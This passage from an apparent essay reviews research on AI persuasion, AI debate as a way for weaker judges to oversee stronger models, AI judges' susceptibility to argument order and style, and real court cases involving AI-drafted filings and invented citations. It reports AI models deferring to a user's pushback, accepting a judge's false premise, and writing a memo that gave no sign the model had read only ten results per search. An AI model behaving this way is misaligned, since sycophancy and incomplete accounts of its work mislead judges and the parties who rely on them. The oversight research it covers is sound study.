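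AI can persuade by voice. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The researchers told the model to hold a position but not to persuade. Opinions moved by about 1 point on an 11-point scale when it argued "not far enough", and by 0.4 in the other direction when it argued "too far". In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people who talked with an AI also changed their views, though they could read a transcript at the same time. Neither experiment compared AI with a human speaker, so the effect of speech on AI's lead over human persuaders remains untested.

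Frantzi and colleagues also found that the model argued one side less directly than the other, which would be a problem in a lawyer, who must be able to argue either side. When it defended the position that feminism had gone too far, it hedged more, changed the subject more often and engaged with only a quarter of opponents' reasons. Participants still rated it about as persuasive as when it argued the other side. There may be fewer good arguments for that position. But if the model's training caused the difference, two clients with equally good cases could get advocates of different quality without noticing.

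Participants in all the comparisons of AI and human persuaders decided alone. Deliberation could make jurors easier or harder to persuade. One juror who recognises a false claim can tell the others, but twelve people will also remember more of a long list of claims than one would. In the mock robbery trial, deliberation improved jurors' knowledge of the facts but didn't correct the lawyers' fallacies, so relying on deliberation against an AI advocate seems unsafe.

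The effects of persuasion also fade over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. This fading offers jurors little protection, since they usually decide soon after the closing speeches. It might help a judge who takes months to write a ruling, unless the judge rereads the AI's brief.

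### Questions of fact

Most of these experiments measured opinions, but a jury has to decide what happened and then act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that supplying information changed attitudes but was a poor way to get people to sign petitions. The amount of information might therefore matter less for actions than for attitudes. But a verdict is an unusual action, because the law requires jurors to base it on what they believe about the evidence.

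Experiments with right and wrong answers come closer to a jury's task. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people earned money for correct quiz answers while a human or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to influence them. The human persuaders earned money for succeeding. Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human persuaders who argued against answers that people were already confident about. The table shows how often people ended up with the answer the persuader wanted.

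| Experiment and persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, human | 85.1% | 35.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, AI | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Jones and colleagues, human | 65% | 33% |
| Jones and colleagues, AI | 78% | 63% |

AI was more persuasive than humans for both right and wrong answers, but its advantage was larger for wrong ones. In the quiz, persuaders succeeded more often when arguing for right answers than for wrong ones, by about 50 percentage points when the persuader was human and 43 when it was AI. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, this gap shrank from 32 points to 15. The change in the Jones experiment could be due to chance, and part of the change in the quiz may have arisen because humans arguing for right answers already succeeded so often that AI had little room to do better. Still, both results suggest that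 a tribunal would be less sensitive to the truth when the advocate is more persuasive.

The human persuaders in these two experiments were ordinary people. Many did not know the subject, and those in the second experiment did worst when arguing for false answers they disbelieved. A trained lawyer might defend a bad case more convincingly, which would make AI's persuasiveness look less unusual.

Jurors start with little knowledge of the case. On policy issues, AI was more persuasive than humans by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. On this evidence, deciding facts does not protect jurors from AI advocacy, and not knowing the facts beforehand may make them more vulnerable to it.

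People learned to distrust an unreliable AI only when they were told the correct answers. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI gave students four right or four wrong answers, then argued against a correct answer that each student was very confident about. Students who had been told the correct answer after each question followed the previously reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Students who hadn't been told followed the reliable AI 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, a difference that could be chance.

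Jurors almost never learn the true answer, but they can check some small points against a document or photograph. Being able to check these could make them more vulnerable on the points they cannot check. Participants agreed with GPT-5 on a question 90% of the time when it had been right on all four earlier questions, compared with 55% when it had been right on only half of them. Human persuaders gained almost nothing from a perfect record. An AI advocate might therefore build trust by being right about every date and measurement in the bakery case, then use that trust to persuade jurors to accept a reconstruction of the fire that none of them can follow.

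## Experiments in which a judge hears two AI advocates

The people in those experiments mostly heard a single persuader, but in a trial the other side can reply. People will have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, which is a problem like a jury's, so AI safety researchers have tested how much an AI opponent helps. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems should argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. They hoped this would favour the truth, because it should be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

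Researchers usually compare a debate between two AI advocates with a condition in which the judge hears only one AI, arguing for an answer that is right half the time. A judge who always believed the single advocate would do no better than chance.

### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues ran the most recent experiments on people, with 507 paid online participants and Claude Opus 4.5 as the advocate. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technical subject, read three rounds of argument, and chose again. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had only funded research and then lost interest. One AI pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban an aircraft that does not work.

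Ninety-two people judged a debate alone, answering the same question before and after it, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who heard a single advocate, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, even though they could question the AI, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The table shows how many people changed their answers.

| | Right at first, then wrong | Wrong at first, then right |
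|---|---|---|
| Two advocates | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| One advocate | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

People who heard two advocates were more than three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one, which is the sensitivity a tribunal needs. People who heard only one abandoned right and wrong answers at almost the same rate.

The final accuracy is still poor for a choice between two statements. In the end, 53 of 92 people were right. Random guessing would average 46, and would land at least that far from 46 in either direction about 18% of the time. The difference in final accuracy between people who heard two advocates and people who heard one could also be due to chance.

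Accuracy started below half partly because the researchers deliberately balanced the sample so that about half the participants held a false general belief, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Debate raised this group's accuracy from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the false statement. It raised the others' accuracy from 62% to 70%. Courts try to exclude jurors who have prejudged a case, so real jurors should be more like the second group. But a skilful opening speech could give them a false picture of the case before they hear the reply.

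### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also calculated how groups would have voted by sorting 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate but never met. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident people's votes, the figures were 45.8% before and 65.3% after, so the weighting raised the number of groups that were right after the debate by only two, from 45 to 47.

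If three people are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote will be right about 65% of the time. Voting helps much less if they all believe the same false claim. A superhuman advocate could make such shared mistakes more common by finding a false claim that convinces nearly everyone.

In another experiment, judges became more confident after discussing a debate, but no more accurate. The 127 participants judged the debate alone and then discussed it by text in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. This is weak evidence about real juries, which deliberate for longer, face to face, and usually have to agree, but it does suggest that a jury's growing confidence is a poor sign that the jury is right.

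### Claims about COVID-19

People judged more accurately in an earlier experiment on a more familiar subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They could question the advocates, which were copies of GPT-4o that could cite sources.

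People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 sessions with a single advocate. With a single advocate, people ended up with the right answer 84% of the time when the advocate was right, but only 37% when it was wrong. About half of those who began with the right answer and then heard an AI argue against it abandoned it.

Debate also gave people a more realistic sense of how much they knew. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Participants scored 0.335 after hearing a single advocate and 0.231 after a debate, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always claiming to be 50% confident.

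### Earlier experiments with a hidden text

The best results come from older experiments in which the advocates could read a text that the judge could not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, most from New York University's debate team, as stand-ins for future AI. They argued over questions about science-fiction stories. Judges saw only the arguments and short quotations that software had checked against the story. The judges were right 84% of the time with two debaters and 74% with one. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, adding a second advocate made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

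A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with stronger models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, human judges were right 88% of the time after an AI debate, 78% after hearing one AI, and 60% without help.

Other early results were less encouraging. According to a review by Carro and colleagues, very short debates did not help human judges in 2022. In 2024, when no text was hidden from them, AI judges did not consistently do better with a debate than when they answered directly.

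The hidden text probably matters because a judge who has not read the story has much to learn, and one genuine quotation may settle the question. Jurors are in a similar position when a dispute depends on a document. In the bakery case, the company's advocate could show jurors the electricity readings so they could see for themselves when the refrigerator stopped drawing power. Checked quotations would help much less with the long reconstruction of the fire, because an advocate could quote every line accurately without showing that the whole calculation was sound.

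Debate also seems to need advocates who respond to each other. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave AI judges two advocates who each defended their own solution to a programming problem without seeing the other's work. In this preliminary test, the judges were less accurate than they were with debate, and the smaller judge was less accurate than when it heard only one advocate. Two separate AI briefs may therefore help a court less than briefs that respond to each other.

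Michael and colleagues expected debate to improve as advocates became more skilled. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater defending the truth had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater would do less often. With a single advocate, the most common problem was that the advocate had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilled advocate could obscure it more effectively.

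Khan and colleagues tested this prediction with AI judges. They made some advocates more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and choosing the version that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive advocates made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate when only one side spoke. This is the best experimental evidence that stronger advocacy on both sides could help a tribunal. But the advocates were 2023 models quoting from stories, and the improvement might not continue once arguments become too difficult for the judge.

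### When one advocate is better

These accuracy figures for AI debates come from contests between copies of the same model. In court, one party may have a much better AI than the other. Khan and colleagues rated their advocates with the Elo system, which chess players use, and the system's formula shows why inequality matters:

chance that the true side wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((false side's rating − true side's rating) ÷ 400))

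If arguing for the truth is worth 100 rating points, the true side beats an equally skilled opponent 64% of the time. That rises to 85% if its advocate is 200 points better than the opponent, and falls to 36% if its advocate is 200 points worse.

When the better advocate is equally likely to be on either side, the judge is right about 60% of the time, not much less than with equal advocates. But the better advocate wins 74% of cases, an unfairness that would barely show up in an experiment that measured only average accuracy.

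### How persuadable AI judges are

Suttle and Lillis measured this kind of unfairness directly, using AI models as judges. They took 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different settings, read the facts and one argument from each side, then chose a winner. The researchers ran 24,000 trials and assigned advocates to sides at random.

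For any two advocates, they calculated a judge's persuadability as follows:

persuadability = difference between the two advocates' wins ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the difference is 50 and persuadability is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means they won equally often, and 0.5 means one always won.

The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge, when averaged over all pairs of advocates. GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, won 63% to just over 90% of its contests against GPT-4o, the weakest, again depending on the judge. The largest commercial models were among the less persuadable judges, but they still chose GPT-5.1 in 66% to 79% of these contests.

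The lower averages slightly exaggerate the effect of skill, because the formula counts a gap in either direction as persuasion. With about 100 trials for each pair, a judge who decided by tossing a coin would still score about 0.04, as if the stronger advocate had won 54% of the time. The results for GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o are more reliable because the same advocate kept winning.

A judge can also score low on persuadability and still judge badly. GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting was the least persuadable of the twenty judges. But when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides' arguments, it changed its decision in 58% of trials. When given only an argument against its original answer, it changed that answer 82% of the time. Its low score seems to result mainly from a failure to distinguish the better advocate from the worse one.

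The order of the arguments affected every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least affected, but it still changed 11% of its decisions when the order changed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had already found that an AI judge favoured whichever advocate spoke second when the two took turns. In 1824, Copley worried that human jurors would also favour whoever spoke last.

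### Legal content and rhetorical form

Suttle and Lillis also tested whether the stronger advocates won by finding better legal points or by presenting their points better. They gave the advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. If the weaker models had been losing because they missed good points, the summary should have helped them catch up.

It helped only a little. Fourteen of the twenty judges became less persuadable, but none of the changes was large enough to rule out chance. The researchers then had an advocate compete against itself, giving the summary to only one side. The version with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, usually by a small margin. These comparisons involved only two advocates and four judges, so they are not independent.

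Legal content therefore had some influence. But the stronger advocates kept most of their advantage when every advocate had the professional lawyers' points, which suggests that much of the advantage came from how they selected, organised or expressed those points. The experiment cannot separate these skills, and selecting the right point for a 300-word argument is not only a matter of style.

The number of arguments an advocate made had no consistent effect, though it had seemed important in political conversations. Five judges significantly favoured the advocate who made more arguments, and three favoured the one who made fewer. This is some evidence that length limits change what makes an advocate persuasive.

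Two law graduates also read 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one in each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Both ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last, so the AI judges may have been responding to something that lawyers do not value.

However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than chance would produce, so their rankings are an unreliable standard. The graduates were also not judges, and they compared arguments for the same side instead of deciding cases. Still, the exercise shows that a court could not easily check how an AI judge ranks arguments by asking one or two lawyers.

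### Giving the tribunal an AI assistant

Some institutions already want AI to help decide cases. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) cites British plans for AI assistants that would analyse cases in the Crown Court, which tries serious criminal cases in England and Wales. It also describes an American Arbitration Association service in which AI leads the arbitration and a human reviews its work.

An assistant that reads both sides' arguments and recommends a winner gives the better advocate a second chance to persuade the judge. The advocate persuades the assistant, and the judge reads a recommendation that appears neutral. The assistant makes the decision worse if the judge would have resisted the original argument.

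Debate also did not reliably make AI judges more accurate in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72% to 48%. Most of the larger models probably knew many of the answers already, an advantage they would not have in a dispute over a particular fire. In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o without special instructions was right after 69.8% of debates, almost exactly as often as people were. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers told both it and the advocates about the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs.

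A judge who discusses the case with an assistant could also influence its advice. Suttle and Lillis asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to decide a case without hearing any arguments, then showed it an argument for the other side. It changed its answer 11% or 18% of the time, depending on its settings. When the argument was presented as a user's reply to the model's first answer, the model changed its answer 55% or 66% of the time. A judge who read one side's brief and repeated its main point to the assistant could therefore mistake the assistant's deference for independent agreement.

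Courts could guard against some of this by running the assistant with the arguments in both orders and comparing models from different companies. If the decision changed with the order, the judge would have reason not to rely on it. Carro and colleagues found that panels of seven different AI judges improved from 58% to 64% through discussion, while panels of copies of one model did not. The varied panels also had different assigned personalities, so the mix of models may not explain all of the improvement. And if every model favors the same polished style, their agreement will not protect the party with the weaker advocate.

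It would be safer to ask the assistant to list the points each side has left unanswered. The judge could check the list against the briefs and ask the parties to fill the gaps. This might partly make up for a weak advocate without letting the assistant choose the winner, but none of these experiments tested it.

### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet combined human judges, real cases and unequal AI advocates in one experiment. Carro and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues tested people, but with evenly matched advocates and short factual claims. Suttle and Lillis used real appeals and unequal advocates, but no human judges. Suttle acknowledges that they do not know whether their models are easier or harder to persuade than human judges, and that finding out would mean experimenting on judges.

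Researchers could in principle test AI advocates on real judges, since Guthrie and his colleagues persuaded 167 magistrate judges to solve problems at a conference. They could use closed cases in which later evidence, such as a DNA test, had settled a disputed fact, and remove that evidence from the file. Judges and mock juries would each hear a strong AI advocate for one side and a weaker one for the other, assigned at random. The results would show how often the stronger advocate won, and how often it won when arguing for the wrong side. Giving half the judges an AI assistant would show whether the assistant reduced or increased those mistakes.

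## AI advocacy in actual courts

Lawyers and litigants have already begun using AI in real cases. Judges have mostly found out when something went wrong, though a few lawyers have publicised their successes.

### Claude answers the justices

Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues before the U.S. Supreme Court, tested an AI advocate on one of his own cases in July 2025. In *Williams v. Reed*, he had represented people waiting for unemployment benefits in Alabama. The Court had to decide whether those people had to finish the state's administrative process before suing under a federal civil rights law. In *Automating oral argument*, Unikowsky describes giving Claude Opus 4 the briefs, the main precedents and some tips on addressing the Court, then having it answer the questions the justices had asked him.

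He left out a couple of questions that made no sense after Claude's answers and tidied the transcript. He then had a synthetic version of his own voice read the answers, and spliced the audio into the Court's recording between the justices' real questions.

Unikowsky concluded that a "robot lawyer" would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate and would soon surpass the best humans, if it had not already. Claude misunderstood a few questions, but its answers were clear, showed familiarity with the record and included some arguments he had not thought of.

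Unikowsky's test is weaker evidence than the recording makes it seem. The justices were responding to him, so none of them could press Claude on a weak answer, and he cut the questions that no longer fitted what Claude had said. He was also the only assessor and knew which answers were Claude's. He had won the real case, so Claude was working from the winning side's brief.

Daniel Ho and Olivia Martin of Stanford repeated the exercise with *TikTok v. Garland*, a free speech case in a federal appeals court. In *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026), they report that on one difficult precedent, the model's first answer included arguments that the government's lawyer had developed only after a judge pressed him. But when they asked a question that misstated what an earlier case had decided, the model accepted the mistake and reasoned from it. A good human advocate would correct a judge who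 made that mistake, because agreeing would give the judge well-argued reasons to keep believing it.

Above the Law's *You Can Replace Supreme Court Lawyers With AI Now* objects that a flawless performance could make oral argument less useful. If the briefs matter more than the hearing, as Unikowsky believes, the hearing may be valuable because a lawyer's hesitation over a hard hypothetical reveals where the case is weak. In Unikowsky's own test, for example, he asked Claude for three ways in which the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition, supported his clients. Claude resisted because the amendment was irrelevant to the case, but it produced three fluent answers when he insisted. Unikowsky counts this as a success, since no human could have done as well on the spot. But a human's struggle to answer would have warned the justices that the connection was far-fetched.

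His best argument for allowing AI is that it could make the two sides more equal. If one lawyer's advocacy rates 7 out of 10 and the other's 4, and AI would bring both up to 8, judges would hear better arguments and the gap in skill would no longer distract them. This fits the experiments in which debate between equal advocates helped judges. But it depends on both sides having equally good AI and on judges being able to follow advocacy at that level.

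### Rehearsing before simulated justices

AI can also help human advocates prepare for a hearing. Neal Katyal, who argued against the Trump administration's tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, says he practised with an AI system trained on the justices' past questions and writings. According to Ho and Martin, he said it predicted one question from Justice Amy Coney Barrett "almost verbatim".

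*Facts & Fictions*, a Princeton-led study by Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, tested how well such simulators work in general. The researchers gave AI models the facts of a case, the legal question and the transcript of the argument so far, and had them predict what a particular justice would say next. Human evaluators, including law students, often found the simulated questions as compelling as the real ones. Most models touched on more than 60% of the legal issues the justices had raised, but even the best model covered only 41% of the finer points within those issues. The models almost never asked hypothetical questions, which justices use to find where an argument fails.

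The simulated justices were also far too agreeable. When an advocate changed sides mid-argument, they objected less than 10% of the time. Practising with them could therefore prepare a lawyer for the likely topics but not for a hostile judge.

The same weaknesses would matter if judges used AI to prepare their own questions. Ho and Martin found that a model spread its questions across the issues in proportion to the space each had in the briefs. Judges often ask instead about what the parties avoided. A judge who relied on the model's list would be unlikely to ask about an awkward fact that an advocate had left out.

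### A small claim in London

The best-documented win with AI help is that of Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant who said that a hospitality business owed her about £7,000. She used Garfield AI, an English law firm whose service is an AI litigation assistant. According to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, Garfield AI prepared the first demand letter, her claim, her response to a counterclaim, four witness statements and the bundle of documents for trial. Her AI fees were around £400, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*.

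The AI did not speak in court. Shortly before the trial, Garfield instructed a junior barrister, Dominic Li, who made the oral submissions and did the cross-examination. Solicitors Journal's *AI lawyer achieves historic court win* dates the three-hour hearing at Wandsworth County Court to 14 May 2026. The judge awarded Taquidir the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim. Li said that the dispute depended on whether there had been an oral agreement and on its terms, and called the advocacy at trial "a fundamentally human exercise".

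Garfield's founder, Philip Young, says the judge "must have been aware" of the AI because its name appeared throughout the papers, yet she did not comment on it. He takes her silence as a compliment, and it at least suggests that the papers caused her no trouble. But Law Gazette notes that the judgment has not been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether the AI's documents, Li's cross-examination or the strength of the claim decided the case. The clearest benefit is that the case went to trial at all, since Young says Taquidir could not have afforded lawyers to prepare it.

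Some litigants without lawyers have used AI to argue their cases. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Help You Win in Court?* describes a self-represented Californian who used only AI tools and got a $55,000 judgment overturned on appeal. In March 2025, another litigant tried to have an AI-generated avatar present his argument to a New York appeals court. The court quickly stopped him, according to The Public's Radio's *A recent high-profile case of AI hallucination serves as a stark warning*.

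### The lawyer who read from his phone

In November 2026, the lawyer Tom Applewhite did roughly what Unikowsky had imagined, except that he read the AI's answers aloud himself. He was representing the plaintiff in *Huffman v. US Steel*, a disability dispute before the federal judge Nancy Rosenstengel in Illinois. Her order of 30 November, quoted at length in *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone* (Wilkins, 2026), describes how he paused after each question, typed on his phone and then read largely from the screen. He first explained that he was "just writing notes" into a system that pulled up the record. When she asked whether he was using AI, he said yes. She told him to argue the case himself, and he carried on.

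Davis (2026), in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*, reports that Judge Rosenstengel wrote that a lawyer, Applewhite, was "almost entirely dependent" on AI to address the court. She saw no sign that he had checked whether the AI's answers were accurate or served his client. She did not sanction him, but she changed her courtroom rules to bar lawyers and self-represented litigants from using AI under any circumstances while presenting an argument or during trial. Applewhite told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly.

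In the passages that Davis and Wilkins quote, Rosenstengel objects to how Applewhite argued and does not identify a wrong answer. Her concern is reasonable, because a lawyer who has not thought about an answer cannot vouch for it or notice that it concedes too much. But the rule is broader than that concern requires, since its wording also appears to forbid using AI to search the record faster, which she distinguished from Applewhite's conduct. It also rules out Unikowsky's most cautious proposal, a pilot in which only people without lawyers could use AI at oral argument.

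She caught Applewhite because he was slow and kept looking at his phone. Unikowsky points out that a judge at a remote hearing cannot tell whether a lawyer is reading from a chatbot on the same screen, and he is sure that unprepared lawyers already do this. The rule also lets lawyers memorise an argument that AI wrote the night before.

### Floods of filings and invented cases

Written filings have given courts more trouble. In September 2026, three judges of Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal criticised a family lawyer, Jaclyn Soroka, for filings they called "AI slop". *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes their warning that busy courts "can drown in a flood of filings that are difficult to navigate". Soroka denied using AI to generate filings. According to *Domstol sågade advokatens "AI-skräp"* (Colliander, 2026), she filed 82 pages when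 given a chance to explain herself, and the court referred her to the Florida Bar for possible discipline. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports that in November the same court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from filing papers on his own behalf after he had "flooded" a trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated.

The Florida judges also said that arguments must be "comprehensible to human readers". This is a reasonable rule against rambling, but a court that applied it strictly would also reject the bakery manufacturer's correct reconstruction of the fire, because neither the judge nor the jury could follow it.

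Invented citations, usually called hallucinations, are the failure courts have documented best. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of rulings about them, which Ho and Martin put at more than 1,800 decisions worldwide. In *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), a Florida appeals court cited his count of 497 American cases in which lawyers had relied on invented material.

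Experienced lawyers have made these mistakes too. In a 2025 insurance case, *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawyer at a large firm used AI to outline a brief and sent the outline, with its false citations, to another firm. Ehrlich's *AI in the courts* (2025) reports that the firms had to pay $31,100 and that their briefs were struck out. The same year, a federal judge disqualified three lawyers from a case over five invented citations, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers off case*. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the offender was a federal government lawyer, and the court described the problem as arising "with alarming frequency".

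These rulings show that courts can catch citations to cases that do not exist, which anyone with a legal database can check in a minute. Charlotin also finds citations to real cases that do not support the point, and someone has to read the case to notice. Misleading omissions are harder still to catch, because the judge must know what is missing. The penalties also understate the burden on courts, since they rarely cover the hours that judges and clerks spend finding the errors.

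### Why blunders are a poor measure

Charlotin's count doesn't measure how often AI fails, because nobody knows how many filings AI has helped to write. Suppose lawyers use AI on 1,000 briefs and 20 contain invented cases. A court that catches all 20 would see 20 AI briefs, all bad, and assume that humans wrote the other 980 unaided. If 10 of those 980 misled the judge with accurate citations and a skilful omission, the court would not notice.

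Publicity about successes is also selective. Garfield had a business reason to announce its win, and Katyal described his AI coach in a TED talk. Garfield says its users have started more than 600 claims, but most of its cases settle before trial, so one victory is little evidence of how its work fares before a judge. We can't infer from the blunders or the successes how often AI has persuaded a court of something false, which is the outcome that matters most here and the one least likely to leave a record.

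### A place for judges to test AI

Ho and Martin want judges to learn about these systems before they have to rule on them. They propose a "playground", a secure website run by the judiciary. Judges and staff could use it to put the same question to models from several companies, inspect the sources and intermediate steps, and compare the answers with known results. Contracts would bar the companies from keeping judges' questions or training on them. Otherwise an AI company with a case before a judge might learn what the judge was thinking. Stanford runs a similar site for nearly 40,000 people, using one or two full-time engineers and spending tens of thousands of dollars a month on models.

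In one demonstration, they asked Claude Fable 5 whether a federal agency had properly answered objections to its repeal of environmental regulations. The model searched 88,800 public comments and wrote a memo with precise citations in 18 minutes. They discovered only by examining its steps that it had read just the top ten results of each search, so it could have missed an important objection. A judge who saw only the memo would have had no reason to suspect this.

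Some courts already use AI tools. The National Center for State Courts opened a private site for judges and court staff to test AI in January 2025, according to its announcement, *AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff* (2025). Some courts are also using AI in live cases. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that two of the state's largest courts are trying a tool that drafts orders and research memos. Ho and Martin cite a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges in which more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily.

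A playground would teach judges how AI makes mistakes, which should help them question a suspicious brief. It would not by itself show how easily AI persuades them, but courts could use it to test this on human judges, which has not yet been done.

### What courts could record

Courts could start by asking, with every filing, whether AI drafted the argument, found the evidence or only checked the citations, and which model the party used. Some have asked for part of this. Law360's *Judges AI orders keep trickling in as fake citations persist* reports that José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, requires parties to identify the AI-generated portions of a document and name the tools. Florida has moved away from requiring disclosure. Benjamin's *AI Disclosures in Court Filings* explains that Miami-Dade's courts began requiring it in January 2026. Jones Day's *Supreme Court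 of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026) reports that in May the state's supreme court replaced such local orders with a single rule, under which whoever signs a filing must certify that its authorities exist and are accurately cited. That rule is simpler and targets the known problem of fake citations, but it gives courts no information about AI filings that are accurate and persuasive.

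Lawyers will not answer honestly about using AI if they expect a penalty or a sceptical judge. A clerk could keep their answers sealed until the case ended, and the court could promise not to punish disclosed use, while still punishing false citations. Courts could also check a random sample of filings for misdescribed cases and important omissions, instead of waiting for an opponent to complain. Comparing the AI filings in the sample with the others would give an error rate, which Charlotin's database cannot provide.

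Judges could measure persuasion by noting their provisional view before a hearing and again afterwards. A court that adopted Unikowsky's pilot could also offer the AI to self-represented litigants by lottery, which would avoid the bias from litigants choosing their own advocates. Comparing the two groups' results would show how much the AI changed who won, but the court would need later evidence that settled the dispute to tell whether the additional wins were deserved.

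## Choosing and profiling jurors by survey and by AI

A court could use a lottery to decide which litigants get an AI advocate, but it does not fully control who sits on the jury. In American jury trials, lawyers can remove some prospective jurors before either side presents evidence. They can also use what they learn about the others to help decide how to argue.

### How lawyers remove jurors

American courts summon a panel of local people and, in a stage called voir dire, question them about whether they can be fair. In most states, the judge decides whether the lawyers may also ask questions (Diamond and Hans, *Fair Juries*, 2023).

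Lawyers can then try to remove people in two ways. In a challenge for cause, a lawyer asks the judge to dismiss someone who cannot be impartial, such as a relative of one of the parties. Lawyers can make any number of these challenges. A peremptory challenge needs no reason, but each side gets only a fixed number of them. For felonies without the death penalty, the number ranges from none in Arizona to twenty in New Jersey. According to the legal scholar Roger Allan Ford, supporters of peremptory challenges argue that each side removes the people most hostile to it, which leaves a moderate jury open to both.

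Brief questioning reveals little about jurors. Gregory Mize, a trial judge in Washington, D.C., began privately interviewing people who had stayed silent when he questioned the whole panel. One of them told him she was the defendant's fiancée. People also misjudge their own fairness. Before the trial of John Walker Lindh, the "American Taliban", a survey respondent promised to be "more than fair" as a juror, but also said an acquittal would be very unacceptable because "he is guilty of something".

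More specific questions predict jurors' decisions better. In an experiment that Diamond and Hans describe, mock jurors decided one of three civil cases. Their answers to basic background questions were unrelated to their decisions, but many of their answers to questions about lawsuits and the kinds of parties involved predicted whom they found liable and how much they awarded. The same questions that help a judge find biased jurors also show each lawyer which fair-minded jurors are likely to favour the other side.

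### From Harrisburg to the consulting industry

Scientific jury selection is the use of surveys and statistics to predict which jurors will favour a side. Its first major use was in 1972, when the government tried seven anti-war activists for conspiracy in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Social scientists helping the defence surveyed local people and concluded that women and Democrats would favour the defence, while religious people, college graduates and subscribers to *Reader's Digest* would favour the prosecution. The surveys suggested that 80% of residents would convict, but the jury did not convict the defendants on any of the serious charges. The trial does not show how much the surveys helped, because any jury might have done the same if the evidence was weak.

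Consultants now sell these methods, mostly to wealthy parties in civil cases. In *Why Jury Consultants Are Now Essential In High-Stakes Trials*, Lat describes a firm that may survey thousands of residents and then present the case to 50 to 100 paid mock jurors over several days. Consultants also look for "stealth jurors", who hide their opinions to get onto the jury but may have revealed them on social media.

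### How well anyone can predict a verdict

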